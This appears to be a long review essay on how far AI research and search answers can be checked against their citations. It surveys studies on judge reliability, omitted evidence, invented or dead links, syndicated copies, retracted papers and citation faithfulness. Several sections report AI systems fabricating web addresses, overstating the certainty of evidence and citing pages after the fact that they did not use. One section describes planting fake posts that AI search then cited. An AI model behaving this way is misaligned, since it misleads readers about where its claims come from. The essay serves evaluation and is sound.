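Two of the three authors checked the judge by scoring 73 claims from Luna, DR Tulu and Gemini themselves, without knowing which system had written them. The two annotators gave the same score to 58% of the claims and were within one point of each other on 96%. GPT-5 matched the first annotator on 56% and came within one point on 93%, so it agreed with a person about as well as a second person did. The paper gives two different sets of values for Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, but GPT-5 comes close to the second annotator in both.

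The percentages of misleading claims are less reliable. Of the claims that GPT-5 scored 3 or more, the first annotator also scored 62% that high. If that proportion held for every system, a person would confirm as misleading about 58% of Gemini's claims on ResearcherBench, compared with the 93% GPT-5 flagged, and 18% of Luna's, compared with 29%. The true shares could be higher, because GPT-5 may have missed misleading claims that the annotator caught, and the paper doesn't report how many.

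GPT-5 also made the gap between systems look wider. On the 73 claims, the first annotator gave Luna an average of 1.96 and Gemini 2.71, while GPT-5 gave them 1.71 and 3.04. Favoritism seems unlikely to explain this, even though GPT-5 and Luna are both OpenAI models, because Google's own Gemini 2.5 Pro put the two systems 1.5 points apart, slightly further than GPT-5 did, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a similar gap. All three models and the annotator ranked the systems in the same order, so the ranking seems fairly solid, but the percentages depend heavily on the judge. The other two models scored more harshly than GPT-5, which leans strict itself in at least one other setting. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 rated the strength of evidence in cancer research slightly lower than experts did.

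The skeptic agent is a more basic worry, because software told to look for objections will usually find some. The procedure provides some protection by telling the skeptic that finding nothing is a common and correct result, and by forbidding the judge to decide by counting quotations. In one worked example, the claim was that reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards would become a mainstream part of training reasoning models. The agents found 61 quotations supporting the claim and 77 against it. The judge gave the claim a 2, because most of the objections concerned where the method works and did little to undermine the forecast.

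That is one example, and the human check doesn't settle the question. The annotators used the judge's rubric, under which the collected quotations count as all the evidence there is, so they were presumably testing the final score and not the collection. In a separate experiment, Luna and Sonnet 5 revised their reports using the collected quotations. Their grades on expert-written criteria rose by 4.4 and 12.0 points, compared with 0.4 and 1.1 when they revised without new material, so the quotations evidently contained something useful. But the revised reports were two to three times as long, which gave them more room to meet the criteria, and the experiment didn't test whether the objections to each claim were fair.

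SmoothScore also detects errors in only one direction, so a report that describes strong evidence as weak would pass.

### Evidence the answer leaves out

Because SmoothScore searches only the cited documents, a report that cites one side of a dispute and summarizes it accurately can get a perfect score. Detecting the omission requires a standard from outside the report.

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) compares AI answers with Cochrane reviews, in which experts assess all the eligible studies on a medical question. In one case, OpenAI's o3-deep-research wrote that large trials had found no statistically significant benefit from early open surgery for bleeding in the brain. The Cochrane reviewers, who considered clot-removal surgery in general, concluded that it may reduce deaths and improve recovery. A reader could check the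 trials named in the AI's answer and still get the wrong overall picture. In another case, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that there was "high-quality evidence" that the DASH diet prevents heart disease, but the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence low to very low.

Jung and colleagues read 20 logs of such runs and found that in 18 the system had made errors in combining the evidence. Some systems turned "very uncertain" findings into claims that a treatment works, even after retrieving the Cochrane review itself. Omissions were common too. In a September 2026 test that kept the reviews out of the search results, seven recent models covered on average between 37% and 48% of the facts in the reviewers' conclusions. Many of the missing facts were probably details that would not have changed the answer, so omissions mislead less often than these figures suggest.

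Models may also mention disagreement less often than people do. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) had models rewrite sentences with citations in scientific papers. In the human originals, 19% of citations contrasted the cited work with something else. In background sections, the models wrote only about half as many contrasting citations as the human authors. Venkit and colleagues also found one-sided answers to debate questions.

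The selection of sources can become one-sided before any writing starts. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how an early supporting document can lead an AI agent to run similar searches, open more supporting results and stop before it finds opposing evidence. They gave two fairly small models 200 medical questions, each with a fixed pool of studies scored from −1 to 1 by which side they favored. Listing the supporting studies first instead of the opposing ones changed the average score of the studies the models read by 0.24, although the pool was the same.

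A reader who opens every link in such a report sees the same skewed selection that the agent saw. Xiao and colleagues can partly correct for the skew, reducing the shift to 0.15. But their method needs the full pool of studies and the probability that the agent would pick each one, and a finished report contains neither.

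## Which document counts as the original

Checking an AI answer against its source can involve four documents, even when the answer has only one link. Suppose an answer gives a country's unemployment rate for March as 4.1% and links to a news portal. The national statistics office published the figure, a news agency wrote a story about it, and the portal republished the story. The AI system read a copy of the portal's page that a search service had stored the day before. By the time a reader clicks the link, the portal may have corrected the story and the office may have revised the figure.

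| Document to check against | What the check can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The text the system retrieved | Whether the system reported its material correctly | Whether that material was complete, current or right |
| The page as it is today | Whether a reader who follows the link will find support | Whether the page had the same text when the system used it |
| A copy or report of someone else's work | Whether somebody else has published the claim | Whether they passed it on correctly |
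| The original | Whether the claim matches what the responsible person or body stated | Whether that person or body was right |

The original is the document that first or officially stated the fact, in the version that the claim relies on. The first document and the official one can differ, for instance when a newspaper prints a leaked figure a day before the statistics office releases it. Which document is the original also depends on the wording of the claim. If the claim is only that a news agency reported a rate of 4.1%, the agency's story is the original, and a later revision by the statistics office doesn't make the claim false.

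The version of a document matters most in law. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of AI answers to questions of Thai law, matches each correct citation to the text of the section in force when the court decided the case and the text in force on September 1, 2026. It labels the citation unchanged, amended or repealed. Someone who checks an answer about an old case against today's statute may find different wording, or no such section, even though the citation is right. The text from the decision date can also be the wrong one, because a court applies the law that was in force when the events happened.

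### Invented addresses and dead pages

A reader who clicks a link and gets an error can't tell whether the page has disappeared or the AI system made up an address that never led to any evidence. If the page has disappeared, it may well have supported the claim, and an archive may still have a copy.

In an April 2026 study, Rao and colleagues estimated that 3% to 13% of cited addresses never existed. They tried to separate these from links that had gone stale. Their software requests each address and sets aside those that open, as well as those that return a "forbidden" error, since many academic publishers send that code to any automated visitor. It looks up the rest in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of saved web pages. If the archive has a copy from any date, the page once existed and the link is stale. Otherwise, the study counts the address as invented.

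The share of failed links that had no archived copy varied a lot between systems. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in deep research mode, 18.5% of addresses failed and 13.3% had no archived copy. For OpenAI's deep research system, 10.1% failed but only 3.5% had no copy, so about two thirds of its broken links had once been real pages. Four other OpenAI models had failure rates between 5% and 9%, and the archive had none of their failed addresses. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that those models wrote addresses without retrieving them, although the four models had only about 110 failed links in total.

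A missing archive copy is weak evidence that any single link was invented. The archive doesn't cover the whole web, so an obscure page that vanished before anyone saved it will count as invented. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this but still call their rates lower bounds, partly because they left out the "forbidden" pages. That reason isn't convincing, because when they opened a sample of those pages in a real browser, 99.7% belonged to working sites.

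*When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (Zhang, 2026) gives a better reason to think that some invented addresses escaped the count. Zhang requested random, non-existent addresses on about 1,500 websites. Of the sites that responded, 13.1% returned code 200, which means success, often with their homepage or an error message written for humans. An invented address on such a site would pass as a working link. The true rate of invention could therefore be higher or lower than the published rate.

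AI models don't cause every broken link. Rao and colleagues also tested a second dataset of 168,021 addresses, taken from the records of the companies' search tools instead of the text of the answers, and 8.2% of them failed. Search indexes that still list deleted pages would explain at least some of this. Links also break in documents written entirely by people. Rao and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that more than 70% of the web addresses in the *Harvard Law Review* no longer led to the cited material.

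Software can fix most of these failures before the reader sees the answer. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links and let them replace the bad ones. The share of failing addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The much smaller GPT-5 nano kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged. For 10% to 20% of addresses the check was inconclusive, mostly because live sites blocked the tool. Onweller and colleagues had the same problem, and list paywalls, robot detection, timeouts and deleted pages as causes of failure.

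### Copies and second-hand reports

A link can work and support the claim but still lead to a copy rather than the original. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a test of eight AI search tools, published by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism in March 2025. The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results.

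Even so, the tools invented links and cited syndicated copies, which are articles republished from another outlet. They often sent users to portals such as Yahoo News, according to The Decoder, and Perplexity frequently cited republished versions of *Texas Tribune* articles. Commercial agreements didn't solve the problem, as ChatGPT correctly identified only one in ten articles from the *San Francisco Chronicle* even though its publisher, Hearst, had a deal with OpenAI.

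An exact copy of an article supports the same claims as the original, so it may be enough for a reader who only wants to confirm a quotation. But a portal's copy may still contain errors that the original publisher has corrected. Copies can also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because links to two portals look like independent confirmation, although both may lead to the work of one reporter.

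The tools in that test, which included Grok-2, are now long out of date, and later studies have measured sourcing more broadly. For the European Broadcasting Union's (EBU) *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed news answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that 31% of the answers had sourcing problems. Gemini's rate was 72%, and the other three were below 25%. A companion toolkit from the BBC/EBU project lists wrong attribution of secondary or syndicated content as a separate kind of failure, but the 31% covers all sourcing problems and doesn't measure how often an answer used a copy in place of the original.

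The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) tested four models on 140 Canadian news articles with web search turned on, and found that they often linked to Canadian news sites. However, a news site may be repeating another outlet's reporting.

Outside news, the mix of sources gives a rough idea of how often a link could lead to an original. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) asked ten models 11,200 real questions from 28 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from medicine to personal finance. Of the citations they could evaluate, 29% led to blogs and social media, 21% to company sites, 17.5% to official institutions and 8.8% to research papers. These categories don't reliably show whether a page is an original. A manufacturer's page is the original for a product's specifications, while a government page may only summarize someone else's study. Still, a reader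 who wants the original source of a medical or legal fact will often have to go at least one step beyond the link.

### Pages that change

A page may differ from what the system read because someone edited it afterward. The system may also have used a copy that was already out of date when it wrote the answer.

Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, measured how old such copies get. In the autumn of 2026 they set up web pages containing unguessable codes and asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI about them through the companies' developer interfaces. They then changed the pages and asked again, logging every visit to their server. OpenAI's system began to give updated answers after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's gave outdated answers for a day or more. Even after OpenAI's system had fetched the new version, about 60% of its follow-up answers were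 still outdated.

The team also asked for public numbers that only go up, such as the count of blocks in the Ethereum blockchain. Google's answers were almost always current. OpenAI's were typically about an hour behind, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven. Such delays matter for a share price or a news story that the publisher has just corrected, but hardly for Claude Shannon's birth date. Only Anthropic's tool recorded when it had fetched a page, and that record goes to the developer, so a person reading the answer would not normally see it.

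The retrieved text can also omit part of the page. xAI's system read only the first half megabyte of a long page, and none of the three companies' systems read text that scripts add as a page loads.

More cited pages are deleted or edited as the years pass. In October 2026, Zhang revisited 4,795 pages cited in ExpertQA, a 2023 collection of AI answers that experts had checked. Based on error codes alone, 11.8% of the addresses were dead. Including addresses that returned a success code but served an error message, a placeholder or a different page raised the figure to 16.0%.

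Zhang then used a language model to check whether the surviving pages still supported the claims. Among claims that were supported in 2023 and whose pages still had readable content, 5.8% were no longer supported. The figure would have been 21.9% if every page that returned a success code had been counted as readable. Most of the difference came from robot checks, block pages, substitute pages and empty page frames, which don't contain the cited text. Any study that downloads cited pages automatically could overstate the failure rate by making the same mistake. The 5.8% is a rough figure, based on fewer than 60 claims, and it leaves out claims whose pages had disappeared or blocked the software.

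These changes are a strong reason to store a snapshot of the text the system retrieved. When today's page doesn't support a claim, a checker needs the snapshot to tell whether the page has changed or the claim never came from the retrieved text. Public archives help only if they saved the page at about the right time. A checksum, a short code computed from a text, takes up much less space than a snapshot, but it can't reveal the old wording. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) uses checksums to detect changes in cited pages from one day to the next.

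A reader with a snapshot also needs the current page, because corrections appear there. An answer can match its snapshot word for word and still repeat an error that the publisher has since fixed.

### Accurate reports of bad sources

A document can fully support a false claim, because the document itself may be wrong. The 2022 paper on GopherCite, a model trained to quote its evidence, warned that "not all claims supported by evidence are true".

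*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers published posts about ten things that didn't exist, then asked ten AI search platforms about them every day for a week. For an invented smart-home device, 47 of 210 answers cited the posts, and for an invented television show, 62 of 210 did. DeepSeek cited none of the posts. An answer that repeated the posts accurately would have passed any test of whether its source supported it. The posts were also the originals, in the sense that nobody had stated those "facts" before. Real subjects should be harder to distort, because other pages compete for the citation.

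A retracted paper is still the original source of its findings, so checking an AI answer against it helps only if the reader sees the retraction notice. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026) tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. Ten were the most cited retracted papers on record, and five were recent retractions. For each paper, the researchers asked the tools for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and then asked whether and why the journal had retracted it.

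ChatGPT 5 did best, with all five answers right for 8 of the 15 papers. Three tools built for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, didn't get all five right for any paper. The researchers suggest that such tools may rely on databases that are slow to pick up retractions. An answer that called a paper "controversial" without mentioning the retraction counted as wrong.

The overviews and article lists matter most to ordinary users, who have no reason to ask about a retraction they haven't heard of. In this part of the study, the number of retracted papers presented without a warning ranged from 2 of 15 for Copilot to 8 of 15 for SciSpace. A tool could also pass by never mentioning the paper, so Copilot's low number doesn't show that it checks for retractions. The study covered only 15 papers, most of them famous cases, so it can't give a general rate, but it does show that tools specialized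 in research can also present retracted papers without a warning.

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines and ran the cited pages through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Of the 19,154 pages they could read, Pangram flagged about 16% as AI-written. The rate was 28% for pages cited by Copilot, 15% for Gemini, 9% for Perplexity and 7% for ChatGPT.

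Pangram made no mistakes on 400 test texts, half of them by people and half by AI. On 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material, it missed 31%. If it missed the same share of the AI-written pages among those cited, and never flagged human writing, the true figure would be about 23%. Allaham and Diakopoulos stress that AI-written text is not necessarily of low quality, and some of the flagged pages were on PubMed Central, a US government archive of medical papers. The finding matters mainly for the search for originals, because an AI-written page about health has usually taken its facts from somewhere else. It may also contain the kinds of errors that readers check sources to catch.

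**Low-credibility sites.** *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat on 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked. The researchers posed as fact-checkers and as people who believed the claims, then looked up each cited site in a database of media ratings. Only 0.7% to 2.3% of the rated sources had low credibility. But the two OpenAI models cited 14 to 20 sources per answer on average, so about one in seven of their conversations included at least one disinformation site, compared with about 4% for Perplexity and Qwen Chat.

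Vykopal and colleagues warn that citations can give "a false sense of reliability". Their study measured support twice, once counting every cited source and once counting only credible ones. For GPT-5, 84.5% of factual statements had support from some cited source and 75.5% from a credible one. Most of that gap probably comes from sites with middling ratings or none, because only 1.4% of GPT-5's statements had support from sites known to be unreliable. Qwen Chat rarely cited such sites, but when it did, they supported around 60% of the factual statements in the answer.

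A site with a decent reputation can still be a poor authority on the question. Seo and colleagues had experts rate how suitable six types of source are for each of ten subject areas. A personal blog, for example, might be suitable for cooking but not for medicine. By this standard, 27.1% of citations led to an unsuitable type of source. Most of those citations reported their source accurately, and 19.8% of all citations had an unsuitable source as their only fault.

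The models that chose the most suitable sources were not the most accurate at reporting them. Of GPT-5's citations, 8% led to unsuitable sources and 42% misreported the source. For a Claude Haiku model, 30% of the sources were unsuitable and 12% of citations misreported them. A reader would therefore need to check different things with each model. The suitability ratings apply to types of source, not individual pages, so a careful blog post by a specialist physician can fail while an outdated page on a health ministry's website passes.

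## Whether the cited source produced the answer

A reader who opens a link and finds the claim on a suitable page still doesn't know whether the model got the claim there. Wallat and colleagues set three conditions for a faithful citation:

- The system retrieved the document, so the model had it in its context.
- The document supports the statement.
- The document causally affected the statement.

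Anyone with the retrieved text can check the first two conditions by reading. The third concerns a process inside the model that may leave no sign in the finished answer.

Their example is the question "What is the capital of Germany?" The model is given document 1, which states that Berlin is the capital, and document 2, which praises Berlin's nightlife. It answers "Berlin" and cites document 1. The model may have taken the answer from document 1, which would make the citation faithful, or it may have produced the answer without using the document and then found one that matched, which is post-rationalization. The output is the same either way, and the citation is correct. A reader would notice a problem only if the model cited document 2, which mentions Berlin but doesn't say it is the capital.

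A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produced the answer, so asking it where it got a fact is not enough. Researchers instead change something in the context or inside the model and check whether the answer or the citation changes.

### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues derive two predictions from their definition. If someone alters the relevant information in a faithfully cited document, the model should change its statement or fall back on other evidence or its memory. And if someone adds irrelevant material while the answer stays the same, the citation should stay where it is. They tested the second prediction, in four steps:

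1. The model answers a question from several retrieved passages and adds citations.
2. The researchers copy a few words from one cited statement into a passage that the model did not cite for it.
3. The same model answers the same question with the edited passage in its context.
4. The researchers check whether the model now cites the edited passage for that statement.

The test used Command R+, a large model that Cohere trained to answer with citations, and real search queries that Wikipedia can answer. The copied statements were usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin", so they added no facts to the edited passage. The model cited the edited passage in 57% of cases when it had rated that passage relevant but left it uncited, in 55% when it had cited the passage for something else, and in 12% when the passage was chosen at random.

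The paper's summary describes the highest of these rates as a lack of faithfulness in "up to 57% of the citations". That rate measures how often one model cited an edited passage, in the variant with the strongest effect. It also seems to leave out answers in which the original statement didn't reappear. The statement reappeared in 63% to 70% of cases, so the 57% would fall to between 36% and 40% if every question were counted.

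### The replication and its control

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test in September on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. They gave it five passages per question and told it to end every sentence with exactly one citation. From each cited sentence, they copied the four consecutive words with the most letters and added them to the end of another passage. To find the same claim in the new answer, they chose the sentence that shared the most words with the original sentence.

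In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still in its context.

A raw count of such cases lacks a comparison, because the model might have cited the edited passage even without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore subtract a control:

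Attributable rate = share citing the passage with the planted words − share citing it without them

For a retrieved passage that the model had not cited, the control must be zero, because deleting the four planted words restores the original context exactly and the researchers had set the model to give the same output for the same input. When they swapped in a passage from an unrelated question, they had to measure the control. Without any planted words, the model cited that passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

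For passages that the model already cited for another sentence, the control showed that counting any citation to the edited passage greatly overstated post-rationalization. That count gave rates of 79% to 90% with the planted words. Without them the rate was 100%, because the researchers had selected these passages for being cited, so the attributable rate was negative. When they counted only citations attached to the right sentence, the attributable rate was between 11% and 20%. Wallat and colleagues describe counting citations for the selected statement, so their 55% probably doesn't have this flaw, but they ran no control.

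The main results are for retrieved passages that the model had not cited. They cover the base model and three search agents that other teams had trained from it.

| Attributable rate | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

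Khan and Bhuyan put the base model's rate on the three Wikipedia datasets at roughly one citation in seven. The combined counts are 145 of 1,123, or 13%. RAGTruth uses other web text and has longer answers, and Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which difference explains the low rates there. Either way, a rate measured on one collection of texts doesn't describe a model in general.

Reinforcement learning taught the three agents to search. An automatic checker compared each final answer with a reference answer, and training strengthened behavior that led to correct answers. If that also taught the agents to cite the passages they rely on, their rates should be lower than the base model's, but none improved detectably. The study was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points in most cases, and none of the twelve confidence intervals includes an improvement that large. R-Search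 did slightly worse than the base model on all four datasets, but the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth.

The likely reason is that the reward never depended on which passage an agent cited. An agent that found the right answer but cited the wrong passage lost no reward. But the test gave the agents five fixed passages instead of letting them search, so it can't rule out an effect on citations during normal use. Search-R1 also gave no answer to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, so the columns don't cover exactly the same claims.

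### What a moved citation proves

These experiments show that a model's choice of citation depends partly on matching words. They don't prove that any given citation in an unedited answer was unfaithful. In the Ledger case, the first answer cited an article that contains the fact, and the model may well have taken the fact from it. The second run shows only that four words were enough to change the citation.

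Khan and Bhuyan describe the cartoon summary as a source that the model did not use, but they didn't test where the answer came from in either run. They also acknowledge another explanation, which is that the edited passage does contain the words of the claim, so a model told to answer from the passages could be following that instruction when it cites this one. They haven't checked the flagged cases by hand to see how often this explanation fits. The planted words always came at the end of a passage, so their position may also have had some effect.

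Citing the same passage both times doesn't prove that a citation is faithful either, because the model could already know the answer and pick the best-matching passage each time. The 14% on Natural Questions is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the share of unfaithful citations in ordinary answers.

Citations also depend on things unrelated to where a fact came from, such as how a page is formatted. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) took 113 recorded searches by GPT-5.4 that had each returned two pages supporting the same fact. They replaced one page with either a prose version or a version with headings and lists, kept the facts the same, and had the model write its answer again. The version with headings and lists got half a citation more per answer on average than the prose version, and the competing page lost almost none. In one example, about how long a passport must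 remain valid for travel, the page got no citations as prose and three or four with headings.

Selvam and Ghosh also repeated 30 of their cases without changing anything, and about 15% of the decisions on whether to cite the page came out differently. Because some citations would change by chance, a planting test on a commercial model would need repeated control runs. This variation also means that when several pages support a claim, the link beside it is poor evidence of which page the model relied on.

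### Looking inside the model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the parts of a model that decide whether to add a citation. They used activation patching on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it processes text, and patching means copying some of them from one run into another to see what changes.

They ran each question twice. In one run the model had a document with the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda". In the other it had a distractor, a sentence of the same form about something else. With the relevant document, the model tended to follow its answer with an opening bracket, the start of a citation. With the distractor, it tended to write a period. The researchers measured how strongly the model preferred the bracket to the period, and calculated a score for each patch:

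Score = (preference after patching − preference with distractor) ÷ (preference with relevant document − preference with distractor)

The score is 0 if copying an activation from the relevant run into the distractor run changes nothing, and 1 if it fully restores the citation.

No single part of the model controlled citation. Disrupting one attention head, a component that moves information between words, removed over 60% of the citation behavior, but patching in any one head typically restored only 10% to 30%. Swapping the activations at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was the same in both runs. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the model marks a name as one that also appears in the document, and that this mark later helps trigger the citation.

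By contrast, the activations at the answer itself, "Kampala", were not among those that most affected the decision to cite. They should have been if that decision depended on the model having taken the answer from the document. The researchers could also change citing almost independently of answering. When they made the components they had identified 20% stronger, the model added over 90% of the citations it had been missing, with hardly any effect on whether its answers were correct.

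This is evidence that citing can follow a shortcut, but it doesn't show that the answers came from memory. The study did not trace how the model produced its answers, so it doesn't show how far answering and citing rely on the same mechanisms. Its distractors were about other subjects, so a matching name was enough to identify the relevant document. A harder test would use a document that names Uganda but doesn't give its capital. The paper also describes a correct answer word as necessary for the citation, which suggests that the answer plays some part in citing. The main experiment covers one small model with one document at a time, while commercial systems use much larger models and many pages.

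### Removing a passage

A more direct way to test causal influence is to delete a passage and see whether the model still gives the same answer. This is a form of what *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls contributive attribution, which identifies sources that influenced a statement. The paper distinguishes it from corroborative attribution, which identifies sources that support the statement.

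*AttriBoT* (2024) gives the formula for the simplest version, called leave-one-out:

Score of a passage = log P(answer | all passages) − log P(answer | all passages except this one)

P is the probability that the model assigns to the answer it gave. Suppose it assigns "Berlin" a probability of 0.8 with document 1 in the context and 0.1 without it. The score is then ln(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1. If the probability stays at 0.8 without the document, the score is 0.

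For 100 passages, the method takes 101 runs of the model. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of runs by removing random groups of sentences and fitting a simple formula that predicts the effect of each sentence. In one example, it took 32 runs for a context of 98 sentences. Both methods require the model's probabilities, which a person reading a finished answer doesn't have.

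Removal tests mislead when two passages contain the same information. Suppose documents 1 and 3 both give Berlin as the capital. If the tester removes either one, the model can still use the other. Each document gets a score near zero, as if the model had used neither, although removing both might change the answer.

Long documents often give the same number in both a chart and a sentence. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this repetition matters. The researchers took questions that models had answered correctly and hid either the one place listed as the official evidence or every place they had found that stated the fact. When the fact appeared in more than one place, 76% to 94% of the answers stayed correct with the official evidence hidden, but only 20% to 53% did with every copy hidden. For 41% to 56% of the answers, a test that hid only the official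 evidence would have wrongly suggested that the model didn't need the fact from the document.

Those percentages come from 25 to 32 answers per model, all chosen because the fact appeared more than once. But such repetition is common. In a separate sample of questions from one standard benchmark, about one in five had a copy of a required fact outside the official evidence. Web search probably returns more copies, since news sites republish each other's articles.

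Yuan and colleagues also point out that when a fact appears in more than one place, removal can't identify which copy the model read. Hiding one copy shows whether that copy was necessary, and hiding all of them shows whether the answer depended on the fact. Repetition can also inflate the scores. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) found that duplicated passages can gain credit without adding information.

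The model's own memory causes a similar problem. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) trained models on cybersecurity texts and compared the scores that four methods gave to passages before and after. After training, the ranking of the passages changed, and three of the four methods tended to give lower scores. The researchers then adapted the methods to tell whether a passage's content was new to the model or already in its training. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

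If a model gives the same answer after a tester removes a passage, it may have ignored the passage the first time, or it may have used it and then relied on its memory, which the tester can't remove. A removal test is unlikely to show which happened for a fact as widely published as Claude Shannon's birth date. The test is more informative when the answer disappears, because then the model needed the passage to produce it.

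### Returned, opened, used

Most users can't run such experiments on a commercial product, but a record of its searches can at least show whether the model opened a page. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) studied how opening a page relates to errors. They collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended, such as the club an athlete plays for, so that an outdated answer would be easy to recognize.

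One prompt gave the date as August 8, 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ran one search, got 18 results and opened none of them. It answered yes and cited an article on PayPal's website, but Enrique Lores had taken over as CEO on March 1. The article was out of date, so it may well have supported the answer.

With OpenAI's own search tool, Luna answered from snippets alone in 53.6% of its searches. Walters and colleagues then gave Luna and five open models the same ten stored results for each fact, running one of the open models in two settings. Luna's share fell to 9.9%, so the search setup evidently matters a good deal. Across the seven configurations, the share ranged from 2.6% for gpt-oss-120b to 76.0% for the small model qwen3-8b.

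Answers written without opening a page were more often wrong in both of the ways the study measured:

| What the model did | Outdated answers | Unfaithful citations |
|---|---|---|
| Opened no page | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Opened a page but did not cite it | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Opened a page and cited it | 1.3% | 2.3% |

Walters and colleagues call a citation "unfaithful" when the cited page contradicts the answer, which is not how Wallat and colleagues use the word. A reader can find such a contradiction by opening the page. A model that answers from memory and then cites a page that agrees would pass this test, so these percentages can't be compared with the 57% or the 14% from the planting tests.

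The table doesn't prove that skipping pages caused the errors. The model that skipped them most often, qwen3-8b, was also the weakest, so some of the gap may reflect differences between models. Opening pages didn't guarantee accurate citations. Although gpt-oss-120b nearly always opened a page, 3.6% of its graded answers cited a page that contradicted them, compared with 1.0% for Luna under the same conditions.

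A model that reads only the snippets may be misled because it will often see both outdated and current information. For the sports facts, 72% of search result sets had a snippet with the athlete's current club, and 70% had one with the old club. Among the open models, 20% of sports answers from snippets alone were outdated, compared with 2% when the model opened and cited a page, though the lower figure is based on only 48 answers.

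The researchers got stronger evidence by supplying the right page directly. They took 50 claims that named an athlete's former club and asked three models whether each was accurate. When the models had to find the page among the search results, gemma-4-31b accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims, gpt-oss-20b 11 of 47 and qwen3-8b 16 of 49. With the athlete's Wikipedia page in the prompt, they accepted 0 of 50, 1 of 50 and 8 of 49. Comparing each model with itself removes the differences between models. But supplying the page also removes the competing search results, so reading the page may not account for all of the improvement.

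The remaining errors show that a model can have the right page in its context and still give the old answer. In another experiment, researchers gave three models a list of facts that included a player's old club, along with his current Wikipedia page. With a page saying that the footballer Anthony Gordon plays for Barcelona, qwen3-8b answered Barcelona, while gpt-oss-20b answered Newcastle United. The researchers used a method that translates a model's intermediate activations into the words they favor at each stage of processing. Even when a model answered with the old club, adding the page had raised the new club's score, but not above the old club's.

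In those failures, the page affected the computation without changing the answer. Models can therefore use a page to different degrees, and a record that a model opened the page can't show how much difference it made. The timing of the question may also matter. When Walters and colleagues repeated the full prompt after each opened page, the models corrected 41 of 157 failed attempts to find an outdated line in a list of facts.

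### Should a reader care where the answer came from?

A reader who has found the claim on the cited page might reasonably object that it doesn't matter whether the page influenced the model. Support depends only on the claim and the source. Worledge and colleagues formally define corroboration in terms of those two things, while their definition of contribution also depends on the model. A lawyer can use a statute to settle whether an AI-written document follows local law, even if the model never saw that statute.

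The objection is largely right for a single claim that somebody has checked. Once a reliable page confirms Shannon's birth date, knowing that a model got the date from its training data rather than the cited source adds little.

But readers don't check most claims in a long report, and for those claims it matters whether the answer came from the cited source. Suppose a reader tests five of a report's 40 citations and finds that all five support their claims. If the model wrote each sentence from the page it cites, the results are evidence that the same process should work for the other 35. If the model wrote from memory and then found pages to match its sentences, the results mostly show that its memory was right about those five facts. They give much less assurance about recent or obscure facts, where its memory is more likely to be outdated or missing, as in the PayPal case.

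There is some evidence that knowing which passages influenced an answer helps catch errors. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used their method to find the sentences that had most influenced each answer from a small Llama model. They then gave the model only those sentences and asked whether the answer was correct. It told right answers from wrong ones better than when it had the entire context. Part of the gain may come from having less text to read, because the model also gave better answers when it answered again from the shortened text.

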